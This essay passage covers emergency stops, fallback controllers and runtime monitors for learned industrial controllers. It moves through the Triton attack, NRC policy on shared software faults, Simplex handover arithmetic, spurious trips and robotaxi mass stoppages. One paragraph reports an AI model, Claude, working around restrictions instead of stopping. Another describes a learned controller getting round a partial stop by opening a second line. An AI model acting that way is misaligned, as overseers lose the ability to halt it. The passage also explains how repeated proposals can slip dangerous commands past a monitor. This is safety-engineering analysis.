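An attacker can also disable a stop. In 2017, intruders reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to change the program in its controllers, using malware that security researchers named Triton. The system, Schneider Electric's Triconex, runs three processors in parallel and compares them. A check between the processors failed, the safety controllers shut the process down, and the search for the cause uncovered the intrusion. The security company FireEye disclosed the attack that December, and in 2022 US prosecutors unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian state research institute.

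The safety system protected the plant by shutting it down when the check failed, as it should. The plant was also lucky, because the shutdown seems to have resulted from a mistake by the intruders. Comparing results from three processors is an excellent defence against a random fault in one of them, but a much weaker one against a program that someone loads into all three.

The PFD arithmetic treats failures as random, but an attacker who can reach both the controller and the stop can cause the demand and disable the protection at the same time. For deliberate attacks, the shared fraction is therefore close to 100 percent. If a plant expected one such attack in 500 years, its overflow risk from attacks would be more than twice its risk from all the random failures behind the 1,140-year figure.

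Plants connect safety systems to their networks to make monitoring and maintenance easier. A learned controller adds another reason, because its supplier will want to collect data and send new versions. If those versions arrive through the same engineering computer that programs the safety system, one stolen password or bad update can affect both the controller and the safety system. A level switch on the tank, wired straight to a relay, has no program that an attacker or a bad update could replace.

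### How the US nuclear regulator treats shared software faults

Reactors have several redundant protection channels, so that one broken part can't prevent a shutdown. If all the channels run the same software, they contain the same bugs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers a shared fault credible even in software that has passed every qualification test.

The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) guides its staff in reviewing digital control and protection systems. It warns that a design defect can survive development, verification, validation and testing, then lie dormant until an unusual plant condition triggers it in every channel at once. It adds that, apart from a few relatively simple designs, nobody can test such systems fully or know all the ways they might fail. Connections between systems make this worse, because functions that once had separate equipment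 now share networks, power supplies and displays.

The NRC accepts testing as a way to rule out a shared fault only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic, and every transition between operating modes, on a system that accurately represents the installed one. A device with ten on-off inputs has 1,024 input combinations, and trying every sequence of four combinations at a thousand tests a second would take about 35 years. Testing this thorough is feasible for a simple relay replacement with two or three inputs, but not for a neural network that reads a dozen continuous measurements.

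The NRC considers such failures too improbable to need the full conservative analysis. It classes them as "beyond design basis" and lets applicants study them under realistic assumptions. But Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, told the commissioners that there was too little experience to quantify their probability with confidence. For the most safety-significant systems, the NRC staff would therefore not approve a quantitative argument that good design had made the shared fault rare enough. The 5 percent in the tank example has the same weakness, because nobody measured it.

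The Commission set its current policy in May 2023, in decision SRM-SECY-22-0076. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) sets out the policy's four points. An applicant must assess whether the plant has enough separate and dissimilar defences, and must analyse each shared failure that the assessment postulates. The applicant must then show that the plant can reasonably prevent or mitigate the failure, or that the failure adds little risk. If the applicant can't show either, the plant needs a "diverse means", which is a different way of doing the same job or another job that protects the plant. It can be automatic or manual and needn't be safety-grade equipment, but it must be reliable enough and unlikely to fail from the same cause.

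The fourth point requires the main control room to have displays and controls, independent of the digital system and different in design, that let operators start the critical safety functions manually. For today's reactors, these functions include controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the core and isolating the containment. The controls don't have to be hardwired, but under NRC guidance they should connect to the safety equipment downstream of anything the shared fault could affect. The applicant also has to show that operators can carry out the actions reliably.

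The 2023 decision loosened the 1993 policy, which always required a diverse means when a shared fault could disable a safety function. An applicant can now assume that the fault is certain to happen and calculate how much the plant's risk rises. If the rise is below one in a million a year for core damage, and below one in ten million a year for a large early release of radioactivity, standard design and testing are enough. The calculation doesn't require the probability of the shared fault, which nobody knows. Applied to the tank, it would mean assuming that the stop never works when the controller fails, and asking whether one overflow in 10 years is tolerable. That might be tolerable for water but isn't for a flammable liquid, so a tank holding flammable liquid would need a diverse stop.

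The other change was to the manual controls. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted applicants to be able to use risk arguments here too. Dorman advised against it because without separate controls, operators could not act if a shared fault took out the digital system. He added that plants could still request exemptions case by case. The commissioners went further than their staff and added a sentence that lets an applicant propose a different approach if the plant design has "a commensurate level of safety". The applicant must still justify any alternative to the standard manual controls, and a clean test record alone is not the justification the policy asks for.

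In December 2025, the NRC proposed a rule, *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), that would write into regulation that safety systems must address common-cause failures. The proposal cites the 2023 policy as current and keeps its flexibility. In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing, with more flexible and risk-informed requirements. In November, it published draft changes to its guidance on digital upgrades. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the draft removes wording that seemed to bar plants from making digital changes to the reactor protection system. The agency wants more digital equipment in these systems, and Dorman credits such equipment with better reliability. Shared faults therefore become a more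 pressing concern, because more of the layers will contain software.

### Why the stop should not need the controller's cooperation

The cheapest way to add an emergency stop is to send the command through the tank's existing controller. The controller already commands the pump and the inlet, so the plant could add a "stop" button to the operator's screen that tells it to shut everything down. This would need no extra wiring, and the button would work in every demonstration as long as the controller was working.

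A stop button that sends a message to the controller would be less reliable when somebody needed it. A frozen program leaves the inlet open and can't respond to the message. A bad update can damage the filling logic and the stop routine together. If faults like these caused half of the dangerous situations that require a stop, the tank would overflow about once in 20 years, and testing the button on a working controller would not reveal the problem. A button that cuts the pump's power through its own wiring works regardless of the software's state, which is also the purpose of the NRC's "downstream" rule.

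A learned controller can defeat a partial stop without malfunctioning or resisting being stopped. Suppose the tank has a second filling line, and the stop closes only the main inlet. The gauge reads low, so the controller opens the second line to bring the level back to 80 percent, as its training rewarded it for doing. The stop therefore has to remove the controller's control of every pump and valve that could keep the hazard going.

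Some evidence from general-purpose AI models suggests that restrictions are unreliable when they are enforced through the model's own behaviour. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on cases it had investigated in which its model Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

A supplier might offer a controller that shuts itself down when it is unsure, but this won't stop a controller that is confidently wrong. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue in *GURU* that a model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never seen, and that its confidence estimate shares all of its blind spots. Their company builds systems that put a separate rule-checker between the model and the equipment, so they stand to gain from this argument. But the tank example supports it, because a controller that trusts a stuck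 gauge is as confident when the tank is 99 percent full as when it is 80 percent full.

The NRC mentions one simple outside check, a watchdog timer, which monitors a regular signal from the digital system and puts the pumps and valves in a safe state if the signal stops. To count as independent, the timer must not depend on that system's software. It would catch a frozen tank controller within seconds, but not one that sends its signal on time while filling the tank based on a false reading.

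## What takes over when an autonomous controller is switched off?

If a process must keep running after its learned controller is switched off, a fallback controller has to take over while it can still prevent an accident. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008).

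### How the Simplex architecture works

The design has three parts. A high-performance controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the process, although nobody has proved it safe. A second controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor determines which of them sets the valves. At each check, perhaps every five seconds, the steps are:

1. The monitor reads the state of the process and the command that the high-performance controller proposes.
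2. It works out every state the process could reach before the next check if that command went through.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the process safe from all of those states, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise it puts the simple controller in charge.
4. Once the process has settled, the monitor gives control back.

The third step contains the switching rule. A state is recoverable if the simple controller can take over from it and keep the process within its safety limits from then on. The high-performance controller stays in charge only while every state it could reach before the next check is recoverable. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that, under this rule, a process that starts in a recoverable state will always remain in one.

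The monitor checks whether a command might lead to instability, and doesn't have to establish whether the command is a good one. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, compares this with sorting a list. A computer can quickly check whether a list is in order, so it can safely try a fast, unverified sorting program and fall back on a slow, verified one if the result is wrong or late. A valve command often has no such check, because nobody can say at the time whether 40 percent open is the right answer. But the monitor can predict where the command would take the process, so Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept the rest.

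Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software that Boeing developed for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha counts the older laws as simple because engineers understand them well. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilize.

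The system needs a simple, reliable core that can perform the critical functions. Having two different controllers isn't enough. Dividing a development budget among diverse versions can make a system either more or less reliable, according to Foo's summary of Sha's 2001 paper in the lecture slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

The guarantee also depends on the monitor and the simple controller running correctly and on time. Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt either one. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that the safety case must examine any sensors, power supplies and processors that the controllers share. A stuck gauge can give false readings to the learned controller, the monitor and the simple controller at once, and the Simplex design doesn't by itself prevent this.

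### Calculating the handover point

The 200-cubic-metre tank fills so slowly that a fallback would have plenty of time, so a narrower vessel better shows what limits the handover. Suppose the same 60 cubic metres an hour flow into a vessel 10 metres tall and about a metre wide, so the level can rise by 0.02 metres a second. The monitor checks the level every 5 seconds, using a gauge that can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres. The fallback controller responds to a high level by closing the inlet valve, which takes 60 seconds.

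While the valve closes, the level can rise by 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 metres. The highest recoverable level is therefore 8.8 metres. The level can rise another 0.1 metres before the next check, and the gauge may be reading 0.1 metres too low. The handover must therefore come at a reading of

$$10 - 0.02 \times (60 + 5) - 0.1 = 8.6 \text{ metres}.$$

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same technique in general terms. Engineers shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin equal to the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between checks.

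Slower or less accurate equipment reduces the range in which the learned controller may operate:

| Equipment | Handover level |
|---|---|
| As above | 8.6 m |
| Gauge error of 0.5 m | 8.2 m |
| Checks every 30 seconds | 8.1 m |
| Valve closes in 120 seconds | 7.4 m |
| All three changes together | 6.5 m |

A learned controller with a target level of 8 metres can't reach it if the valve takes more than 90 seconds to close, because the fallback would take over first. A faster valve would solve this, but retraining the controller wouldn't. Other protections can also reduce the range of levels in which the controller can operate. If an independent trip cuts the pump at 9.5 metres, and the plant wants to avoid a trip after every handover, engineers have to treat 9.5 metres as the brim. This lowers the handover to 8.1 metres, only 0.1 metres above the target.

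Engineers can recover some of this range by refining the calculation, though each refinement adds an assumption that someone has to verify. The calculation assumes full flow until the valve is shut. If the flow instead falls steadily over the 60 seconds, the level rises by only 0.6 metres, and the handover can wait until 9.2 metres. The monitor can also take account of the proposed command, as the one in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) does when it predicts the state one control period ahead. If the controller is holding the valve a quarter open, the valve lets in a quarter of the flow and takes a quarter of the time to close. The level can then rise by at most 0.1 metres between the check and full closure, so the controller could stay in charge up to a reading of 9.8 metres.

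The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the autonomous controller. If it returned control as soon as the reading fell below 8.6 metres, the two controllers might alternate every few seconds and wear out the valve. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* requires the fallback to keep control for a minimum time, so that the process settles before the autonomous controller resumes. A lower return threshold, such as 7.5 metres, serves the same purpose.

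### Replacing the learned controller without a new safety argument

The figure of 8.6 metres doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so engineers might be able to retrain or replace it without redoing the safety argument. That would be useful for a supplier who updates the controller every month. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when skipping that step is justified.

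They call the monitor a gate, and require it to define a whole set of permitted commands that contains no dangerous one. The learned controller must have no way to reach the valves except through the gate. Engineers must also have certified in advance that the fallback keeps the process safe. Under these conditions, the probability of a safety violation over a given period is at most

$$\Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta.$$

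Here $\Gamma$ is the chance that the true state ever lies outside the range the gate allows for, such as when the gauge is off by more than 0.1 metres. Each $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance that the gate miscalculates the permitted set at step $t$, which is zero for a fixed rule such as the 8.6-metre limit. $\eta$ is the remaining risk that the advance certification is wrong. With a fixed rule, if $\Gamma$ and $\eta$ are each one in a thousand for a year of operation, the total is at most two in a thousand, whichever version of the controller is running. A worse controller triggers the fallback more often but doesn't raise this bound.

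However, the certification has to hold for every possible controller, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose a new version moves the inlet valve ten times as often as the old one. The valve wears, its closing time grows from 60 to 120 seconds, and the correct handover level falls to 7.4 metres. The gate's limit is still 8.6 metres, which is now unsafe.

Wan and colleagues also show that a common kind of gate doesn't meet their conditions. Suppose the gate tests each proposed command separately and wrongly passes 5 percent of dangerous ones. If the controller proposes another command after every rejection and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous command gets through is 40 percent with ten dangerous proposals and 92 percent with fifty. This can happen even if the controller isn't malicious, because many planning programs normally try again after a rejection.

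A second result concerns what the gate can observe. Suppose the gauge shows 8 metres, either because the level is 8 metres or because the gauge stuck there while the level rose to 9.5. Filling is safe in the first case and dangerous in the second. Let $\bar\alpha$ be the chance that the gate permits filling when it is dangerous, and $\beta$ the chance that it blocks filling when it is safe. Let $\delta$ measure how well the readings distinguish the two cases, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Then

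$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1.$$

If the controller normally holds the level steady, a frozen reading looks just like good control, so $\delta$ is close to 0. A gate that permits filling 95 percent of the time when the level is fine will then permit it about as often when the vessel is nearly full. No cleverer rule can avoid this. A second gauge that works differently would raise $\delta$. Without one, engineers have to rule out a stuck gauge in the design, restrict the controller to commands that are safe in both cases, or hand over to the fallback. The fallback must then also be safe without a trustworthy reading. Shutting the inlet prevents overfilling without a reading, whereas holding the level at 8 metres requires one.

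### Needless handovers and missed ones

A monitor that allows for the worst case will often intervene when nothing is wrong. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to measure how serious this drawback can be. They made a self-driving car's learned software miss a parked obstacle. An independent safety layer, which used laser measurements and simple geometry, could brake the car to a full stop.

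When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car without the safety layer hit it in all ten runs, and the layer prevented every collision. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the car finished its route every time without the layer but in only one run in ten with it, because the layer couldn't detect which lane the obstacle was in and braked anyway.

Bansal and colleagues then let the safety layer use the learned software's estimate of the lane boundaries, so that it could ease off the accelerator for obstacles in the next lane instead of braking hard. The car finished seven runs in ten, still without a collision. In a separate simulation, the safety layer passed information about the obstacle to the car's planner, which could look for another route before the car braked. The car completed 29 of 39 runs.

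Safety standards usually forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified learned software. Bansal and colleagues prove that lane detection is an acceptable exception if it is independent of obstacle detection, since the layer still protects against a failure of obstacle detection alone. If both fail, the new design protects less well than the old one. In their car, one neural network performs both functions using the same camera and laser data, so a joint failure is quite plausible. The experiments also assume correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles. They show that the new design can avoid much of the unnecessary braking, but it makes the safety layer depend on learned software.

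A monitor can also fail to intervene because its checks don't cover everything that needs protecting. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) simulated cars that received faulty instructions, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and the cars completed 44 percent of their missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised this to 73 percent. For the narrow vessel, a monitor that guards only against overflow would let the learned controller drain it completely and cut off the supply to the unit downstream. If that would be dangerous, the monitor also needs a lower limit and a fallback that can refill the vessel.

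### From the model to the machine

The monitor also has to finish its calculations in time. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes two working systems with neural networks as the main controllers. One balanced a pendulum upright and the other drove a small rover along a corridor. In each, the neural network and the safety software ran on the same chip, separated by a hypervisor, which is software that divides a computer into isolated parts.

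The pendulum's controller had to produce a new command every 4 milliseconds, and the neural network sometimes took 3.98 milliseconds to compute its output. Late output also triggered the fallback. To save computing time, Nesti and colleagues did not predict the next state and based the decision to switch only on the current one. They acknowledge that a single bad command could in principle make the pendulum unrecoverable before the next check. This never happened in their experiments, probably because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They returned control to the network only when an index of instability had fallen to a tenth of its limit.

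On the rover, the safety software lowered the speed limit in two steps as an obstacle came closer, then stopped the rover and held it there until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the software triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. It also slowed the rover when they simulated an attack that doubled the speed commands from the network. They kept the safety zones at the sides narrow because wider ones would have caused many false stops in a two-metre corridor.

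*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the switching rule carries over from a mathematical model to a real robot. The robot had to stay within one metre of a path while the researchers repeatedly reversed its steering commands. Of its two fallback controllers, the one that drove at 1 metre a second could recover from a wider range of positions than the one that drove at 1.5 metres a second. The monitor let the main controller continue as long as either fallback could recover, and it could switch between fallbacks during a recovery.

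In a simulation that used the same equations as the safety proof, predicting one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough. In 1,000 runs of each set-up, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. Having both fallbacks available gave the main controller slightly more room, letting it drift 0.44 metres on average before the monitor intervened, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the individual fallbacks.

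On the physical robot, the one-step rule failed in every set-up, and in one run the robot ended up more than 11 metres off the path. The model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Predicting ten steps ahead kept the robot within a metre of the path when it had only one fallback. With both fallbacks available, the robot exceeded that limit three times, by up to 11 centimetres. These violations occurred when the monitor switched directly to the faster fallback, so the feature that widened the range in simulation made the real robot less safe. Only predicting 15 steps ahead kept the robot within a metre of the path in every set-up.

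Jäger and colleagues then used a 12-step prediction with a neural network on an urban test track. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path in three runs and needed about one brief intervention per run. These results are encouraging, but three runs are too few to tell us much about rare failures. They also had not tested a 12-step prediction on the circular tracks where the 10-step one failed.

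The proof was correct for the robot described by the equations. For the narrow vessel, the figures of 60 seconds and 0.02 metres a second likewise need to come from measurements of the real valve and inflow, with a margin for anything the model omits. Zheng and colleagues' runtime assurance design similarly takes the monitor's thresholds from tests, which also reveal how the learned controller fails, and takes the properties the monitor enforces from verification.

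### What Google and ENEOS kept

Two early industrial users of learned controllers kept a way back to ordinary operation. In 2016, Google began using a learned system to recommend settings for cooling its data centres. Its operators found that reviewing and entering the recommendations took too much effort, so in 2017 Google let the system control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how direct control worked.

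Every five minutes, the cloud-based system read thousands of sensors and predicted how different settings would affect energy use. It discarded settings with low-confidence predictions and checked the best remaining ones against limits the operators had listed. It then sent the commands to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits. If the learned system violated a safety constraint, control passed automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI control at any time, and the on-site rules that had previously run the cooling would take over smoothly.

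These protections aren't equally strong. The system searched billions of possible settings, which makes it more likely to find one that it wrongly rates as both excellent and certain. Wan and colleagues found the same selection effect with repeated proposals. The local check against fixed limits is safer in this respect, because a setting outside the limits stays outside them however many settings the system tries.

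Google reported that energy savings grew from 12 percent to about 30 percent in nine months. It had limited the system to a narrow range of conditions, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. But with a wider range, the fallback must be able to take over in more conditions. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was impressed that the system had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal. If the operators had switched it off then, the old rules would have taken over a plant that was colder than they usually kept it. Their long record is weak evidence of how they would perform from that state. Boeing's rule for the 777 avoids this problem by keeping the aircraft in conditions the older controller can manage.

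ENEOS Materials has no older automatic controller to return to, so its operators take over the distillation column by hand. That can work because the column changes slowly. A person who needs five minutes to understand the situation and act would be too slow for the narrow vessel, where the level can rise by 6 metres in that time. To leave enough time, the handover would have to happen when the level is at 2.6 metres. On the 200-cubic-metre tank, the level would rise by only 2.5 percent of the height in five minutes.

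A plant may also need its fallback for much longer than an operator's shift. In the Dragos article, Robert M. Lee asks whether companies could still run their plants manually or on older systems if an AI supplier went bankrupt or was bought. A fallback that only shuts a valve would protect the vessel the first night but couldn't run the plant for the three months it might take to find another supplier. The plant would need a controller that can do the whole job, even if less efficiently.

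### Keeping a fallback in working order

The better a learned controller works, the less often its fallback runs, and a fallback that rarely runs becomes less reliable. At the tank, someone might replace the inlet valve and retune only the learned controller. A software upgrade might rename a sensor signal that the old program reads. The engineers who understood the old program retire, and operators who used to run the process by hand get out of practice. Nobody notices these problems because they cause no trouble while the learned controller is running. The plant may then be worse off than if it had no fallback, because its managers accept risks on the assumption that the fallback works.

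Suppose changes like these disable the fallback once every five years on average, and the fault stays hidden until somebody tries to use it. After ten years without use, the chance that the fallback no longer works is 86 percent. If the plant switches to it once a year and repairs any faults it finds, the chance that it is broken at any given moment is about 9 percent. With monthly switches, the chance is less than 1 percent. The same calculation applies to a hidden fault in an emergency stop. Regular use is therefore the best answer to the objection that fallbacks decay.

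Handovers reduce the savings from a learned controller, but often not by much. If the plant at Yokkaichi went back to manual control for one day a month, it would lose only about 3 percent of its steam savings. The greater risk may be that a switch upsets the process or spoils a batch. Engineers can reduce this risk by first running the old program in the background and comparing its commands with the position of the real valve. This would reveal a missing sensor signal without moving anything, but it wouldn't show whether the old program can control the process.

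A useful exercise also has to resemble a handover that the plant may need. Switching over in calm conditions with the vessel at 5 metres is a poor test of a handover at 8.6. Engineers can rehearse the difficult case safely by doing everything 2 metres lower. They let the vessel fill at full speed, hand over at 6.6 metres and check whether the level stays below 8. If it rises by 1.6 metres while the valve closes, instead of 1.2, the valve now takes about 80 seconds to close, and the real handover limit must come down to 8.2 metres until someone repairs it.

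Each exercise should end with a check that the monitor and the fallback are ready for use again, because a test can leave a protection disabled, as happened to the level switch at Buncefield. The plant should also repeat the exercise after any change to the valve, the gauge or the learned controller's permitted range, without waiting for the next monthly date. If the operators consider even a planned handover too dangerous, they can't count on the fallback in an emergency and should either improve it or plan to shut the process down instead.

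## When does stopping do more harm than continuing?

A shutdown interrupts a service, strains equipment and makes a restart necessary, even when it may seem the cautious choice. This harm is usually justified if the danger was real. A spurious trip causes the same harm with no safety benefit, which is the main operational argument against extra protection.

### What a spurious trip costs

Many spurious trips result from designs that engineers chose for safety. Suppose a tank's level switch passes a current that holds the inlet valve open against a spring. When the tank is too full, the switch breaks the current and the spring closes the valve. A corroded wire or a blown fuse also breaks the current, so the valve closes even if the tank is half empty. If closing the valve required a current instead, these faults would not close it, but a cut wire could leave the tank unprotected without anyone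 noticing. As *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* explains, systems that shut a process down when a part fails or power is lost are prone to interrupting it needlessly.

Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, list lost production, stress on equipment and hazards during restoration as possible results of an unnecessary shutdown. Closing a tank's inlet does little harm to the tank, but the unit upstream may have to shut down too, and a hot column that stops suddenly cools unevenly, which strains its welds and seals. A shutdown can also be safe with respect to one hazard and dangerous with respect to another, as The Petro Solutions' *What is the Spurious Trip?* points out. For example, closing the tank's inlet prevents an overflow but may raise the pressure in the upstream pipe.

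Restarting is probably the most dangerous part of stopping a plant. The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, reports that process safety incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation, a figure from the industry-sponsored Center for Chemical Process Safety. Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new ‘Safety Digest’* cites a 2010 study, led by ExxonMobil, in which half of the incidents happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. If such events take up a tenth of a plant's time, incidents are about nine times as frequent per hour during them as in steady running.

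CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (2005) gives several reasons why restarting a plant after a shutdown is dangerous. Start-up instructions are often inexact, and operators get little practice. Feed tanks may be empty, or a manual valve may be in the wrong position. Managers want to resume production, and operators may be tired after working long hours during the shutdown. In 2001, three workers at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, died when they opened a pressurized vessel of hot plastic after a failed start-up.

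These statistics are old and fairly rough. LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents* says that newer data to check the 50 percent figure are not readily available, though the industry generally accepts it. The figures also include planned start-ups after major maintenance, when much of the equipment is new or modified. Restarting after a brief false trip may be safer, although the operators have no time to prepare for it.

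### Why staff bypass protection

A better controller makes a larger share of trips false. Suppose the tank's controller causes one dangerous demand every 10 years, and its trip goes off falsely once every five years. One trip in three is then genuine. If a new controller causes a tenth as many demands and the false trip rate stays the same, only one trip in 21 is genuine. On a site with 50 tanks using the new controller, operators would see about ten false trips a year and one genuine trip every two years.

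Operators who come to expect false trips may bypass the protection, perhaps by bridging the switch with wire. Something similar happened with the general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in 2010, killing 11 people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told investigators that the alarm was set not to sound automatically because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning.

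If staff keep the trip bypassed 10 percent of the time, a tank with the original controller overflows about once in 93 years instead of once in 1,140, which is no better than with the red button alone. Frequent false trips that lead staff to bypass the trip can therefore leave a plant less safe than a slightly less sensitive trip would. According to The Petro Solutions, the process industry standard IEC 61511 requires a plant to specify the highest rate of false trips it will accept for each safety function.

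### A break-even for the tank

An automatic trip pays for itself if

$$d \times D > s \times c,$$

where $d$ is the number of disasters it averts each year, $D$ is the cost of a disaster, $s$ is the number of spurious trips a year and $c$ is the cost of each one. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from a real plant.

Suppose that, without the trip, the controller would overfill the tank once every 10 years, and that one overflow in a hundred would cause an explosion costing $500 million. The trip then averts about 0.001 explosions a year. It also goes off falsely 0.2 times a year, and each false trip costs $1 million.

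| | Original controller | Controller ten times safer |
|---|---|---|
| Explosions averted per year | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Value of averting them | $0.5 million | $0.05 million |
| Cost of spurious trips | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Net value of the trip per year | +$0.3 million | −$0.15 million |

The harm from spurious trips is the same in both columns because faults in the trip system itself cause them. Validating the controller makes it safer but doesn't prevent a corroded wire in the level switch from causing a trip.

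The trip is no longer worthwhile once the controller is 2.5 times safer than the original, or one overfill in 25 years. By the rule of three, a plant could demonstrate that rate with 75 tank-years of operation without an overfill, or one year on 75 similar tanks. This is the strongest form of the operational case, because the plant doesn't have to show that its controller is nearly perfect.

However, the low testing requirement depends on the assumption that only one overflow in a hundred explodes. If every overflow caused a $500 million disaster, the break-even controller would have to overfill the tank less than once in 2,500 years, and the trial would take 7,500 tank-years. Engineers can't safely spill flammable liquid hundreds of times to measure the share of overflows that explode, so they have to estimate it from past accidents and models of how vapour spreads.

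### What the sum leaves out

The figures so far do not include deaths. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules. If the explosion would kill ten people, counting their deaths at that value raises the trip's annual benefit with the safer controller from $50,000 to $63,000, which is still less than the cost of the spurious trips. But many people would object to a company weighing its neighbours' lives against its own lost production at that price. British law, for example, requires a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, and a cost of about three times the benefit might not qualify.

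The sum also treats the controller's failure rate as known. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the new controller is really no safer than the old one. The trip's expected benefit is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.05 = 0.2 \text{ million dollars a year},$$

which exactly covers its cost. A plant that wants to remove the trip therefore has to be more than two-thirds sure of the improvement. That isn't a very demanding standard, but the plant has to meet it for the conditions ahead, including ones that the trial didn't cover.

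Restarts can also cause explosions, which reduces the trip's safety benefit. With the safer controller, the trip prevents 0.0001 explosions a year and causes 0.2 needless restarts. If more than one restart in 2,000 led to a similar explosion, the trip would cause more explosions than it prevented, even without counting lost production. With the original controller, the limit is one restart in 200. A storage tank is easy to restart, so its risk is probably far below either limit, but the risk for a refinery unit that takes two days to heat up may not be.

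Finally, this calculation includes only explosions. An overflow that doesn't ignite still pollutes the ground and may injure someone. If each overflow cost $15 million to clean up, the trip would save another $150,000 a year with the safer controller and would break even again.

### Robotaxis that stop together

The break-even treats each stop as a separate event, but a fault or an unusual situation can stop many machines at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the cut knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks, and that many of Waymo's roughly 1,000 cars in the city stopped and blocked traffic.

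Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and can request a confirmation check before crossing. eWEEK's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes Waymo as saying that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the San Francisco blackout, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion.

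Suppose cars must wait for answers from a remote team that can handle 20 requests a minute. At 15 requests a minute, nobody waits long. At 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. Waiting is a sensible precaution for one car at one junction, and tests on single cars would probably show it working well.

Axios warns that in an earthquake, flood or fire, hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency responders. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Waymo also planned an update that would let cars cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights are out. The update should reduce the queue, but it would also remove some human checks in a situation the cars rarely encounter.

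A more dangerous stoppage occurred in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the roads, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the suspected failure had triggered safety stops, and that there were minor collisions but no injuries. The software's safe state was a standstill, even in a live traffic lane. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars standing in the middle lane of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides.

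On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic (Popa, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, 2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked California for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November that year, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

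### The data centres that left the grid

Northern Virginia has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres. When the grid voltage dips, each centre switches to batteries almost instantly to protect its computers, and generators can take over if the problem lasts. The switching is automatic and doesn't need machine learning.

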